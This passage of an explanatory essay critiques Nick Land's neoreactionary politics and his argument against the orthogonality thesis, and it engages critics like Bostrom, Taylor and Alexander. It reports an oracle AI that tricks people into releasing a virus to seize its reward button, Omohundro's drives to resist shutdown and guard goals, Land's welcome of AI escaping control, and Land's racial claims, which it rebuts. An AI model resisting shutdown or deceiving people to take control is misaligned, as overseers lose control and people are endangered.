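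Land's main evidence is the disgust that neoreaction provokes. He told Bauer and Tomažin (2017), in *The Only Thing I Would Impose is Fragmentation*, that an extreme "allergic" response shows the movement has touched something real. But people respond the same way to false and insulting claims, so their disgust doesn't show whether a claim is true. The theory does better as a description of professions whose members think alike and penalise dissent. As an account of who rules, it has to explain why Brexit won the referendum and Donald Trump won two elections when most professors and editors opposed both.

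### A state with shareholders

The name neocameralism comes from cameralism, the science of administration in the eighteenth-century German states. Yarvin would divide a country's ownership into tradable shares. Each share carries a fixed fraction of the state's profit and one vote for the board, which hires and fires the managers. The share price is meant to correct the caretaker's short-sightedness because it reflects all the profit investors expect in future. If a manager strips the country for a quick gain, the shares fall at once.

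In the transition Land describes, people first have to give up the belief that a state belongs to its citizens. Someone then works out who currently holds power by asking whom businesses pay for political favours and how much those favours are worth. Judges, officials, journalists and academics receive shares in proportion to their power, so the scheme buys the Cathedral out instead of overthrowing it. Voters also get something, to the extent that they are thought worth bribing. Once the owners have appointed a chief executive, residents with a complaint can contact customer service or move away, an arrangement Land sums up as "No voice, free exit." He thinks that taking an interest in politics would by then look "semi-criminal".

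The terms "exit" and "voice" come from a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman, who did not treat exit as a complete substitute for voice. He worried that the customers who care most about quality leave first, so the organisation loses the people most likely to make it improve.

Yarvin names Frederick the Great's Prussia, Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai as the closest historical examples of the system he proposes. They show that a government with little democracy can run a safe and prosperous place, though Singapore does hold regular elections. They are weaker evidence for shareholder ownership and minimal government, because none of them sold shares in itself and Singapore's government built the flats where most of its residents live.

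### Why fragmentation comes first

The scheme needs many competing states, an arrangement Yarvin calls Patchwork. Land told Bauer and Tomažin that neoreaction is simply Yarvin's philosophy of Patchwork and neocameralism. He said fragmentation was the only thing he would want to impose, and everything else was tactics. He meant this only for the English-speaking countries, which in his view have long settled disputes by separating, as the Puritans and the American rebels did. He was living in Shanghai and declined to say how China should be governed.

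Land wants small, separate states because they can test ideas. An experiment can refute a scientific theory and a market can bankrupt a firm, whatever the majority thinks, and Land wants governments to face a similar test. If one small state tries a bad idea, the idea fails there and the other states learn from it. He applied this even to "blood and soil" nationalism, which he called a dead end and wanted to see fail on a small scale.

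This is the proposal's best argument, but it supports small units, which can still hold elections. Switzerland has 26 cantons with their own taxes and schools, and Swiss citizens vote more often than almost anyone. Land would need to show that voting spoils the experiment, and for this he relies on the claim about time preference.

Fragmentation also connects Land's politics with his theory of acceleration. A hundred rival states would find it very hard to agree to slow a technology down, and any state that restricted it would lose companies to its neighbours. The competition that his argument about lost control depends on would then be permanent. This system would be very different from rule by a single superintelligence. Readers who think the competition is dangerous will see it as the strongest reason to reject Patchwork.

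### Bitcoin and the missing sovereign

States that share no government still need a way to establish who owns what. In *Crypto-Current*, a long text on Bitcoin and philosophy, Land treats Bitcoin as the first working solution.

A digital coin is only data, which anyone can copy, so a cheat might spend the same coin twice. Banks normally prevent this by keeping the accounts, and customers have to trust the bank and the state that licenses it. Bitcoin, which somebody using the name Satoshi Nakamoto announced by email on 1 November 2008, gives everybody a copy of the accounts. Roughly every ten minutes, computers known as miners compete to solve a puzzle that takes enormous calculation to solve but almost none to check. The winner adds the next block of payments and collects some new coins. Each block carries a mathematical fingerprint of the one before it, so a cheat who wanted to alter an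 old payment would have to redo every later puzzle and overtake all the other miners. In practice, that takes more than half of the network's computing power.

Land is attracted to a form of rule that works without a ruler. The miners who produce the money are also its "final financial arbitrators", and they protect the system by trying to get rich from it. He even suggests that the blockchain, the shared record of payments, will eventually be subject to no standard of reality except its own. Noys, the critic who gave accelerationism its name, writes in the Australian Humanities Review that Land is celebrating the dissolution of social solidarity.

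Events partly support Land. When China banned mining in 2021, the Bitcoin network lost about half its computing power and recovered within months as miners started up elsewhere. But Bitcoin's record settles only who owns bitcoins. If it listed houses, and a squatter refused to leave one, the owner would still have to call the police. Users also argue about the rules. A dispute over the size of blocks lasted for years before a group broke away in 2017 to found Bitcoin Cash. Land can count that as exit, since both sides kept their coins, though they had campaigned a good deal first. In 2016 most users of Ethereum, a rival network, made what looks very much like a political decision when they agreed to rewrite its record and undo a large theft.

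### The racial writings

Much of the second half of *The Dark Enlightenment* is about race. Land argues that East Asian cities are safe because heredity, culture or both make their people prudent and polite, and he describes the violent districts of Western cities as barbarism. He writes that stereotypes generally have "high statistical truth-value". He treats the belief that all human groups have the same innate potential as a religious tenet that people hold regardless of evidence. He discusses the journalist John Derbyshire at length and with sympathy. The magazine National Review dropped Derbyshire in 2012 after he published an article advising his children, in effect, to avoid black people. Land presents "white flight", which he describes as "all exit and no voice", as a model for the whole movement. The term refers to the departure of white Americans from the cities to the suburbs.

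Land rejects white nationalism because he thinks a politics of white solidarity would destroy what it claims to defend, not because he thinks it unjust. In his account, modern institutions arose in north-western Europe because people there had weak loyalties to kin and tribe. He nevertheless credits racist bloggers with an impressive weight of fact. The series ends with the biologist John H. Campbell, who imagined small elites rewriting their own genes until, after ten generations, they were as far above present-day humans as we are above apes. Land calls the point at which a population merges with its technology the bionic horizon, and says that racial quarrels look trivial from that point.

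In a 2014 blog post, Land used similar reasoning to forecast "hyper-racism". People increasingly marry partners with similar education and income, which he treats as signs of intelligence. He thought this trend, together with genetic engineering, would set the elite apart genetically. Neither this forecast nor the older racial claims are well supported. Most human genetic variation lies within populations, and nobody has shown that differences between racial groups in test scores or crime have genetic causes.

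In a passage reproduced on Collegium Wikia from *The Decline of Politics in the Name of Science*, Lê (2018) distinguishes Land from white nationalists and conservatives because they value capitalism for what it does for people, whereas he values it for making people obsolete. This distinction holds for Land's theory of acceleration, whose premises about feedback, time and competition do not depend on any claim about race.

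Land's politics are harder to separate from his views on race. A note under his table says that the growth figures assume a "moderately competent population", and that other countries go straight to the zombies, his image for social collapse. His favourite modern example of exit, white flight, is also racial, and he is wrong to treat it as free of politics. The federal government insured the mortgages and paid for most of the motorways, while lending rules and clauses in property deeds kept black families from following.

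The archived Wikipedia article *Nick Land* reports that he insists the alt-right, a populist and partly anti-capitalist movement, is "a very different beast" from neoreaction. It also says that his accelerationism has come to include explicitly racist views and that people increasingly recognise him as an inspiration for the alt-right. These statements are compatible, because the alt-right can draw on his work even if he sees it as a separate movement. Bauer and Tomažin confronted him with a tweet in which he said that he liked plenty of immigrants and black people, but not the "grievance-mongers, rioters, street-criminals, and Jihadists". After two long silences, he talked about social disorder and why young people put up with it, but said nothing about race.

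The former student who wrote about Land for Prospect traces these views to Land's time at Warwick. Land had wanted since then to debunk the idea that everyone belongs to one humanity, which is the basis for universal rights.

### What leaving costs

In his table, Land gives social democracy a high score for exit. A Dane or a Canadian can already emigrate, so neocameralism would take away their vote without making them any freer to leave.

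Few people leave their country even when they are allowed to. The United Nations counted about 304 million people living outside their country of birth in 2024, under 4 per cent of the world's population. Moving means finding work, and often learning a language and leaving parents behind. If a move costs a family the equivalent of 40,000 dollars and it would stay in the new country for ten years, its present government can overcharge it by nearly 4,000 dollars a year before the family would gain by leaving. A profit-seeking state would therefore save its good offers for people who can move easily, as tax authorities already do with the very rich.

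Exit also requires another state to let people in, and a company-state gains nothing by admitting someone who is old, ill and poor. Yarvin recognized this problem in his 2008 Patchwork essays. After joking about turning unproductive residents into biodiesel, he proposed keeping them in sealed cells with a virtual-reality world to live in. That seems hard to reconcile with the idea of a state that serves its residents as customers.

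The deepest problem comes from Yarvin's premise, which Land accepts, that sovereignty cannot be "caged" because a constitution means whatever the sovereign says it means. If nobody can make a sovereign obey a constitution, nobody can make it keep its borders open or pay its shareholders either. Yarvin replies that a state that locked its residents in would frighten off new ones and its shares would fall, and that the owners could hold cryptographic keys needed to fire the army's weapons. But a falling share price is much less of a threat to a manager who has decided to ignore the shareholders than to one who fears them. The keys would protect the owners only until the soldiers found weapons without locks, and they would not help residents whom the owners themselves wanted to stop from leaving.

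The Point credits neoreactionaries with the most concrete plan anyone offers for an exit from the status quo. The plan is less detailed on how small states would deal with big ones. Iraq overran Kuwait in two days in 1990, and an alliance led by the United States had to retake it. Hong Kong, one of Yarvin's models, lost most of its autonomy after Beijing imposed a security law in 2020. Neoreactionaries can answer that Singapore and Liechtenstein have lasted, that war is bad for profits, and that small states can form alliances. But the members of an alliance have to agree on rules for who pays and who commands.

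Próspera, a privately run zone on a Honduran island, shows how this has worked in practice. It wrote many of its own commercial rules. One of its investors was a fund run by Patri Friedman, whom Land quotes calling free exit "the only Universal Human Right". The Honduran congress repealed the law behind such zones in 2022, and the supreme court struck them down in 2024. Although the project was meant to leave politics behind, its company relied on international law, seeking nearly 11 billion dollars in compensation from Honduras through a tribunal that states had created by treaty.

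### Politics among the owners

Shareholders form parties, as other voters do. The English East India Company had shares and an elected board, and it governed Bengal from the 1760s. Its large shareholders split their holdings among friends to create extra votes in the struggle for control. The company kept collecting taxes through the famine of 1769–70, in which millions may have died, and raised its dividend soon afterwards. In 1773 Parliament had to rescue it with a loan and began to regulate it. A neoreactionary could fairly say that Bengal's peasants had no competing state to go to, and that the company's officials were robbing its shareholders as well. But the second point is a reason to doubt that shares make managers careful.

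Neocameralism would therefore move politics to the boardroom, and the transition would require more politics than an ordinary election, because somebody would have to decide how many shares a judge or a newspaper is worth. Brassier complained that Land had moved from "Politics is dead" to standard reactionary positions. This is a little unfair to the theory, since old reactionaries wanted monarchy and established religion, and Land told Bauer and Tomažin that he could not see what people who wanted such things were doing in a movement that calls itself new. The complaint does apply to his opinions on crime, welfare and race, where little besides the vocabulary is new.

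Land explained the change to Bauer and Tomažin by saying that nobody can build a lasting movement on social collapse. Disorder always provokes a reaction and the reaction wins, he said, which makes chaos "a bad flag for acceleration". When they remarked that his talk of a programme made him sound like a left accelerationist, he admitted, "Yes, there is that problem". He added that anyone who wants to act consistently, even an enthusiast for chaos, has a programme of some sort.

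## Would a superintelligence want anything except more intelligence?

Land's company-states would clear the way for techno-capital, which in his theory ends in machine intelligence. Most AI safety researchers think such a machine could pursue almost any goal, depending on how people built and trained it. Land thinks a very intelligent machine could keep only the goal of becoming more intelligent. If he is right, nobody could keep a superintelligence governing well or curing diseases once it became intelligent enough to abandon those goals.

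In this debate, a machine "wants" something if it chooses its actions by how much they help bring it about, whether or not the machine has feelings.

### Different goals, similar means

Land argues against the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom stated in a 2012 paper, "The Superintelligent Will". According to the thesis, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and matching means to ends. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else.

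The stock example is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has no other standard by which it could judge paperclips pointless, which answers the common objection that such a clever machine would see that they are. Bostrom adds that even if there are moral truths that motivate anyone who grasps them, a machine could be superb at planning and still be unable to grasp them.

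The orthogonality thesis claims that an intelligent agent could have almost any goal, not that all goals are equally likely or that an AI made by people would have a random one. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend Bostrom's modest claim and then reason as if they had established a bolder one, that intelligence and motivation have almost no connection in practice. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* presents two forms of the thesis from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI risk researcher. The weak form is that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. The strong form adds that the existence of such an agent involves no difficulty beyond computing how to reach its goal. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine an alien who credibly offers a million dollars for every paperclip. People could work out how to make a great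 many without any special trouble, and a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same reasoning.

Bostrom's thesis allows goals to differ without limit. Steve Omohundro had already described what different goals have in common in a 2008 paper, "The Basic AI Drives". His example is a robot built to win at chess. It can't win games if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to resist. More computing power and better programming would help it win, so it has reasons to acquire resources and improve itself. It would win fewer chess games if someone changed its goal to draughts, so it also has a reason to protect its goal. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, and expects them in any sufficiently advanced system unless the designers counteract them.

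Together, the two papers imply that machines with very different final goals would behave alike for a long time. A paperclip maximiser and a machine built to cure cancer would both begin by securing electricity, computers and their own survival.

### Are the drives the only real ends?

On his blog Outside In, from 2013 onwards, Land accepted the drives but rejected the final goals. The blogger Malcolm Pollack reproduces and criticises the central passage of Land's "Against Orthogonality" in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017). In it, Land writes that "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes". His evidence comes from biology: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." A terminal value is a final goal, and hypertrophy is overgrowth. For example, our ancestors needed sugar to stay alive, and people now want it for its own sake.

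This history is plausible, but it counts against Land's conclusion. If a means can become an end, an agent can want it even when it no longer serves its original purpose, as a couple who use contraception want sex without offspring. Evolution has produced many such wants, and most of them have little to do with intelligence.

In "Stupid Monsters", another post, Land observes that large, independent brains were absent from the biological record until a few million years ago. He takes this as a sign that "mind-slaving", or holding a powerful mind to a purpose from outside it, is close to impossible. Once brains did become large, their owners stopped serving their genes. AI safety researchers also cite this escape as evidence that alignment is hard, but they disagree with Land about what a mind pursues after such an escape. Human beings took up many different pursuits, including religious life,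 chess and gambling.

In "Against Orthogonality", Land lists the drives as self-preservation, efficiency, resource acquisition and creativity. He leaves out the drive to protect one's goals. That drive is awkward for his argument, because if every advanced mind has it, a paperclip maximiser always has a reason to remain one.

Vincent Lê's *Artificial Will* defends a similar view on philosophical grounds, drawing on Nietzsche's will to power. Lê argues that a goal-directed system can reach its ends only through means such as cognitive enhancement, creativity and resources. Since these means are conditions for willing anything at all, he concludes that they are built into every intelligent system and that acquiring them is the true end of intelligence. He is arguing against Bostrom and the "neorationalists", including Brassier and the Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani, who think a true intelligence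 can keep revising its own goals and norms. He objects that both Bostrom and the neorationalists refuse to look for ends in the nature of intelligence because they think "ought" can't be derived from "is".

The argument moves too quickly from "every end requires means" to "means are the real end". Every human project requires breathing, but that doesn't mean people live in order to breathe. Goals can also limit how much of a means anyone needs. Pollack points out that someone who learns to read in order to read *Hamlet* can stop taking lessons once the play makes sense. Lê could answer that a goal like "as many paperclips as possible" sets no such limit, so the pursuit of means would continue indefinitely. Omohundro would agree, but the machine might still turn its means into paperclips at some point, and Lê's argument would have to rule that out.

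### Gandhi and the second pill

Yudkowsky uses a story about Gandhi to illustrate why an agent would protect its goals. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he knows that he would then kill, and he now opposes killing. A paperclip maximiser would refuse a new goal for the same reason.

In "Will-to-Think", Land replies that this case is too easy, because Gandhi knows in advance what the pill will do to him. In Land's version, the pill makes Gandhi vastly more intelligent and may also change his values, perhaps radically. Gandhi cannot predict how, since only someone who has taken the pill could think the changes through. Land calls the desire to take it the will-to-think. He asks whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing. He thinks that anyone who says yes must either give reasons for ranking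 something above thought, and so rely on thought to do the ranking, or give none and leave the argument. The only question left is which side will win, and Land expects it to be the side that thinks.

Jessica Taylor, who used to work at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed this post in her 2024 review of *Xenosystems*, a book collected from Land's blog. The review appeared on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place, and one reader there objected that Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for a way to become more intelligent that is less likely to disturb his values. He could first try to work out what preserving a value means, or which methods of thinking tend to reach sound conclusions. In each case he would be taking intelligence seriously without having to swallow something with unknown effects.

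Taylor agreed that Land was overconfident, but thought the pill represented something real, because people who think hard about ethics do change their values. The reader answered that some people think hard about ethics, conclude that there are no moral facts, and keep the values they had.

The reader's first objection seems to me to defeat the dilemma as Land states it. His charge of self-contradiction is also weaker than it looks, because trusting intelligence to work out how to reach a goal is different from trusting it to choose the goal. A patient can rely on a surgeon's judgement about how to operate and still decide for herself whether to have the operation.

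Taylor thought Land had refuted people who speak as if human values were already complete and needed only a powerful machine to carry them out. Nobody's present values cover how to arrange a galaxy, so people would have to extend them by thinking, and they would change in the process. But she did not think he had refuted Yudkowsky's more technical version of the view. A machine very close to a perfect paperclip maximiser still seemed possible to her in theory, and she asked how anyone would defeat it once it existed.

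When a pseudonymous admirer, lumpenspace, later posted a selection of Land's pieces on the forum, several readers complained about the style and the politics. One of them wrote out the dispute as a dialogue. Land's side says that all advanced minds share certain values, and the other side replies that those values are instrumental and the thesis already allows for them. Land's side then says a superintelligence will see that its final goal is stupid and drop it. The other side asks where that decision would come from, and in the dialogue Land's only answer is to accuse his opponents of human chauvinism.

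### Taylor's middle position

In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Taylor pictures intelligence and goals as two axes of a graph. If they are orthogonal, intelligence can increase while the goal stays the same. Land calls his alternative a diagonal but never defines it exactly, so Taylor defines it as the claim that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She rejects both this claim and the strong form of orthogonality. In her view, a mind's values shift as it becomes more intelligent, but different minds do not all end up with the same values.

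Taylor's most intuitive argument is that every goal is stated in terms of some picture of what exists, and a mind that learns more may have to replace that picture. A machine built to make paperclips might at first understand the world in terms of objects like wire and desks. If it comes to think in terms of quantum fields, it has to decide which states of those fields count as paperclips, and its original instruction may not determine the answer. Researchers have looked for a general way to translate goals from an old picture into a new one, but Taylor finds their solutions unsatisfying.

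She also argues that beliefs and values are hard to separate. In standard decision theory, an agent picks the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ P(w) · U(r(a, w)),

where *w* runs over the possible states of the world, P(w) is the probability the agent gives to each, r(a, w) is the outcome of the action in that state, and U is how much the agent values that outcome. Taylor shows that one can raise the probability of some states and scale down the values of outcomes in those states to match, and every choice will stay the same.

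Suppose Anna thinks the chance of rain is 20 per cent. She would lose 10 points by getting wet, and she loses 1 point by carrying an umbrella, whatever the weather. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 2 points, so she takes it. Ben gives rain twice the odds that Anna does, which makes its probability one third, but whatever happens in the rain matters half as much to him. His expected loss is about 1.67 points if he leaves his umbrella and 0.83 if he takes it. Both figures are five-sixths of Anna's, so he takes his umbrella too. Someone who watched only their choices could not tell that Anna and Ben differ.

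Taylor argues that if nothing in behaviour distinguishes a mind's values from its beliefs, we should not assume that the values stay fixed while the beliefs change with learning. The mathematics is sound, but it limits what an observer can infer, and an engineer might still store a goal in a separate part of the program. Taylor considers another argument stronger. A person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the drink he started with. More intelligent agents tend to notice such cycles and remove them, which requires changing some of their preferences.

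She argues against full convergence because even ideal reasoning leaves some things open. Two perfect reasoners can assign different probabilities to a statement that nobody can prove or test, and they can value different outcomes. She guesses that the angle between intelligence and values is about 3 degrees, which would be close to Land's diagonal, though she admits it's unclear what this number means.

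Wei Dai replied that alignment matters as much as ever if superintelligences can end up with different values and only some of those values resemble ours. He added that Yudkowsky had long ago allowed for values that change on reflection, which puts Taylor closer to Yudkowsky than to Land on what to do. This seems right, because the choice of route is unimportant, as Land claims, only if every route leads to the same outcome, and Taylor's arguments don't show that.

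### Reinvesting and spending

Land's second argument does not depend on what any mind would decide on reflection. He argues that even if paperclip maximisers can exist, they would have to compete with machines that devote no resources to paperclips. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, a post that reaches his conclusion from evolutionary theory, predicts that an AI without this overhead would displace the others. It compares an AI's initial goal to a pencil balanced on its point, which may stand for some time but does not return upright after it falls.

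Suppose two systems each start with one unit of resources. One reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a period. The other could grow as fast, but it spends some of its resources on a goal and grows by only 8 per cent. After 100 periods the first has about 13,781 units and the second about 2,200, a ratio of roughly 6.3 to 1. If the first can then take the second's resources, the second system disappears, and so does its goal.

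The standard reply is that a system with a fixed goal can wait. The table assumes that one unit of resources makes one unit of paperclips.

| Strategy over 100 periods | Resources at the end | Paperclips already made |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reinvest everything, with no other goal | 13,781 | 0 |
| Make some paperclips every period | 2,200 | 550 |
| Reinvest everything, then make paperclips | 13,781 | 0 |

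A patient paperclip maximiser grows as large as a system that wants only more intelligence. It can then turn its 13,781 units into paperclips, whereas an impatient one, which makes paperclips as it grows, reaches a total of only about 2,750. A machine that wants paperclips therefore has a strong reason to make none for a long time. If it reinvests everything for 90 periods, then starts spending and grows at 8 per cent for the last ten, its rival ends up only 1.2 times as large. Because selection acts on what systems do, and the two do the same thing until the spending starts, this kind of competition removes impatient systems without selecting between goals.

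Land's side can ask when it would ever be safe for a superintelligence to divert resources from growth to its other goals. If a rival is always ready to overtake whichever system does so first, a paperclip maximiser has to put off making paperclips forever, and the future will look just as Land says, whatever the machines want. I think this is the best form of his argument, but it holds only if the competition lasts. One system might defeat all the others, or the rivals might make an agreement that they can enforce. Growth itself must also end, because resources within reach are finite, and a system with nothing left to reinvest in loses no growth by using resources for its other goals. It would still have to defend itself, so much then depends on whether defence takes fewer resources than attack.

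### Does a fixed goal slow a mind down?

In April 2026 lumpenspace published a new defence of Land's position, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*. The paper grants that strange minds are possible and that intelligence does not bring morality with it, but denies that a reflective, self-improving system would stay tied to a crude goal left over from training. On this account, even a paperclip maximiser that makes no paperclips is at a disadvantage against a rival that values intelligence directly. The maximiser has to keep the idea of a paperclip intact as its understanding of physics changes, reject changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable, and go on treating paperclips as its final goal after learning that the goal was an accident of training.

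Such drawbacks may well exist, and the outcome depends on how much they slow growth. If they lower it from 10 per cent to 9, the rival is 2.5 times as large after 100 periods. If they lower it to 9.99 per cent, the rival is less than 1 per cent larger after 100 periods. It would need about 10,000 periods to be 2.5 times as large, and nothing physical grows at 10 per cent for that long. The rival would also have a translation problem. "More intelligence" is no clearer an instruction than "more paperclips", because a machine that revises its theory of minds must decide again what counts as intelligence, and at which tasks.

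The essay uses human beings as weak evidence that goals widen as minds improve. The urge to explore the next valley became the urge to map the background radiation of the universe, and humans who once competed for status within a small band now compete by building rockets and studying category theory. These are good examples of old wants taking on new objects, but they don't show those wants giving way to a wish for intelligence as such.

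One commenter on the essay questioned whether competition favours intelligence at all. Thinking uses energy and time, so selection works against more intelligence than a situation requires. The commenter imagined "locusts", simple probes that copy themselves from star to star and are just clever enough to consume any energy they find. Another reader pointed to ants, which have done extremely well without much intelligence. Defenders replied that the most intelligent species on Earth controls most of its resources, and that a force with good strategists would beat a swarm of probes.

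There is evidence both for and against the claim that selection favors ever greater intelligence. Human intelligence opened up coal, oil and uranium, which no other animal could use. But the human brain takes about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and most lineages have done without large brains. Selection favors intelligence when it opens up a new source of energy or keeps off an enemy. If every source within reach were already in use, less intelligent competitors such as locusts might have the advantage. Land's argument therefore needs the further premise that there is always something left for a better mind to discover.

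The essay fairly presents its most serious difficulty, which is that a machine with a stupid goal, such as making paperclips, might win once and then prevent all further competition. lumpenspace answers that permanently controlling a solar system would be very hard, since the winner would have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it cannot fully model. But the winner could need intelligence as a means of holding on to power and still have making paperclips as its final goal.

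Unlike Land, lumpenspace says what would count as evidence against the view. It would support orthogonality in practice if increasingly capable models kept their literal training goals through large changes in how they understand the world, or if self-modifying systems protected the goals they inherited. The essay cites no experiments on either point.

### Pythia, welcomed and feared

"Pythia Unbound" is Land's response to a magazine article about the dangers of AI. Pythia, the priestess who spoke for the oracle at Delphi, is his name for a superintelligence that has escaped its makers. The article describes an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions and gets a button press for each correct answer. It gives good answers until people depend on it. When they ask for a cure for a rare disease, it supplies the genetic code for a virus that is really a tiny machine under its control. The virus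 turns the Earth into equipment for pressing the button and protecting it, even from the eventual expansion of the Sun.

The article offers this as a warning. Land welcomes the prospect, except that he wants the oracle to forget the button and rebuild the solar system to increase its own intelligence. He thinks that aligning such a mind is both futile, because it will outgrow whatever goal people give it, and a form of bondage. These objections are hard to reconcile, since people cannot enslave a mind they cannot control, though Land could say that the attempt wastes time and cripples machines in the meantime.

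Land's charge of bondage also assumes what he is trying to prove, that every mind fundamentally wants more intelligence. A slave has aims of his own that a master overrides, but without that assumption, a machine built to want clean rivers has no earlier aim to override. People did not choose their first desires either, and few regard their love for their children as slavery. The charge would be stronger against people who built a machine with one set of wants and then forced it to serve another.

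An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum borrows the name Pythia and accepts much of Land's forecast. It argues that agents which invest less than they could in their own power will lose to agents whose power compounds faster, and that the same pressure operates inside a single mind, among parts that behave like small agents. It also explains Land's invasion from the future in ordinary terms, as the effect of an agent's predictions on what it does now.

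Land celebrates this outcome, but the essay considers it a catastrophe. Everyone on Earth would die, and the machine would consume the planet, the Sun and everything else it could reach, solely for its own growth. The essay does not consider this inevitable. A superintelligence with good values might keep them by checking itself for drift and restoring an earlier copy when it found any, much as a ball can rest in a hollow halfway up a hill as long as nothing knocks it out. On this view, a benevolent machine (the gardener of some hopeful accounts) is the main alternative to Pythia, and today's training methods fall far short of producing one.

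The ball and the pencil are rival pictures of the same thing, with negative feedback in the ball and positive feedback in the pencil. Engineers know how to build negative feedback. For example, a machine could keep three copies of its goal and correct any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy independently has a one in a thousand chance of corruption between checks, two or more will be corrupted at once about three times in a million. These checks guard against accidents, but they would do less about the problem Taylor raises, because a machine that has to reinterpret its goal when its picture of the world changes may make the same doubtful choice in all three copies.

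### From winning to being good

In his posts, Land conflates what a superintelligence would want, what competition would select, and what is good. He could be right about any one of these and wrong about the others. A mind might want paperclips and lose the competition, or a machine that nobody would call intelligent might win it.

Even if every superintelligence wanted only to become more intelligent, this fact about machine psychology would not make intelligence the highest good, just as a universal human taste for sugar would not make sugar the highest good. Even if such machines would also defeat all others, concluding that their victory would be good requires a premise about value, and Land's forecasts don't contain one.

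Land could add the premise that whatever wins is good. That would make smallpox good until vaccination defeated it in the 1970s. The locusts make this problem worse, as the commenter who imagined them noticed. If they would outcompete every thinking machine, anyone who judges by victory must welcome a universe of nearly mindless probes. If Land would still prefer the thinking machines, he has a standard of value other than winning, which his forecast does not support.

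Another candidate is that intelligence is good in itself. People can reasonably hold this, and Land evidently does. But it is a moral claim like any other, and it has to be weighed against happiness, freedom and the lives of eight billion people.

In a post called "Hell-Baked", Land replies that everything we value came out of a long and merciless process of selection, and that no part of us stands outside that process to judge it. The first claim may be true, but it doesn't show that the process is good. Surgeons learned a great deal from war, yet that isn't a reason to start more wars. People can also judge what happens in nature while being part of it, just as they can criticise something said in a language while speaking that language.

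Pollack turns the argument round, reasoning that if nature has no higher purpose, nothing requires him to follow the direction in which it happens to be moving. He is therefore free to care about the health of human societies or simply to love his neighbour. "Either way, though, I'm with the monkeys", he writes, alluding to "monkey business", Land's phrase for purely human concerns. Negarestani objects to the way the position is argued, complaining in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (Triple Ampersand, 2025), an openly polemical reply to Land and his followers, that it "immunizes itself against reasons". The complaint fits "Will-to-Think", where Land leaves the dispute to be settled by whichever side wins.

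Appealing to the will-to-think also defends Land's view better than appealing to victory does. Most people believe that careful thought improves their values, and Taylor says she would take Land's pill. Perhaps a much better thinker would have much better values. But reflection improves my values because I start from things I care about and judge my conclusions by them. A machine that started from other concerns could reason far better than I do and still reach conclusions I wouldn't have reached.

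lumpenspace takes up the worry that nothing worthwhile would survive the loss of human values. The essay concedes that the values of today's human beings are fragile, but doubts that value as such is. Other kinds of mind might go on producing understanding, agency and beauty, so a universe without people at its centre need not be worthless. This is a serious point, and some who would welcome humanity's replacement by machines rely on something like it. It also rests on understanding and beauty being good, which is a judgement people can make without predicting who will win.

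The prediction makes that hope harder to sustain. If a machine loses by diverting resources to paperclips, it also loses by diverting them to music, friendship or understanding for its own sake. Only the kinds of beauty and knowledge that helped a machine compete would last. The fixed goals that lumpenspace expects competition to remove would include those that might have made a future without human beings worth having.

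## Could a superintelligence govern on humanity's behalf?

If Land is wrong about machine minds, and a superintelligence can keep a goal people gave it, as the orthogonality thesis allows, then politics could end much more happily than he expects. Parliaments could become unnecessary, as water carriers did when mains water arrived.

The popular image of rule by superintelligence is Banks's Culture, a society run by artificial Minds. Besides Musk, Altman and the others, Boucher and McAvan name two more heads of AI companies who admire it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called the novels the best picture of a future with machines of human-level intelligence and beyond, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic cites one of them, *The Player of Games*, in an essay. Banks was a socialist who hated the super-rich, so journalists have wondered whether such readers understood him. Boucher and McAvan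 think the misreading comes partly from the books themselves. The Culture's secret service, Special Circumstances, does evil to bring about good, and the novels make a "post-political order" seem normal. The head of an AI company can conclude from them that abundance later requires upheaval now, and that nobody needs to vote on it.

The novels contain more politics than this criticism suggests. In Banks's fictional history, the Culture's people vote on whether to fight a rival civilisation, and a pacifist faction secedes. But a Mind is so much better at arguing than a citizen that the citizen cannot tell whether the Mind is right or just persuasive.

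### Alexander's case for a gardener

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made the best-known argument for this hope. Moloch is the ancient god of child sacrifice, whom Allen Ginsberg blames for prisons, factories and war in his poem "Howl". Alexander uses the name for whatever keeps a system going when everyone inside it would prefer another.

One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning 1,000 dollars a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake 1 dollar a month, so if all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs 300 dollars a month. If everyone runs one, everyone earns 700. But an owner who switches his filter off saves 300 dollars and loses only 1, so he earns 999. The others have the same reason to switch theirs off, until the lake is ruined. An owner who then switches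 his filter back on alone loses 299 dollars a month.

Alexander finds the same pattern in arms races, in sweatshops whose owners would pay more if their rivals did, and on an imagined island where the rats who give up art to look for food outbreed the artists. Whenever people can gain an advantage by giving up something they value, somebody does it, and the rest have to follow or lose. Afterwards they have all given it up, and nobody is further ahead of the others than before.

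Alexander gives four reasons why this has not yet ruined everything. Resources are sometimes plentiful enough for people to spend some on music. Bodies have limits, so a slave-owner who works his slaves without food or sleep gets less out of them. Companies have to attract customers and workers, and politicians have to attract voters. Finally, people coordinate through laws, guilds and social disapproval. He expects technology to weaken the first three. Minds that can copy themselves would soon use up any surplus, machines do not need sleep, and a company that has automated its work has no workers to attract.

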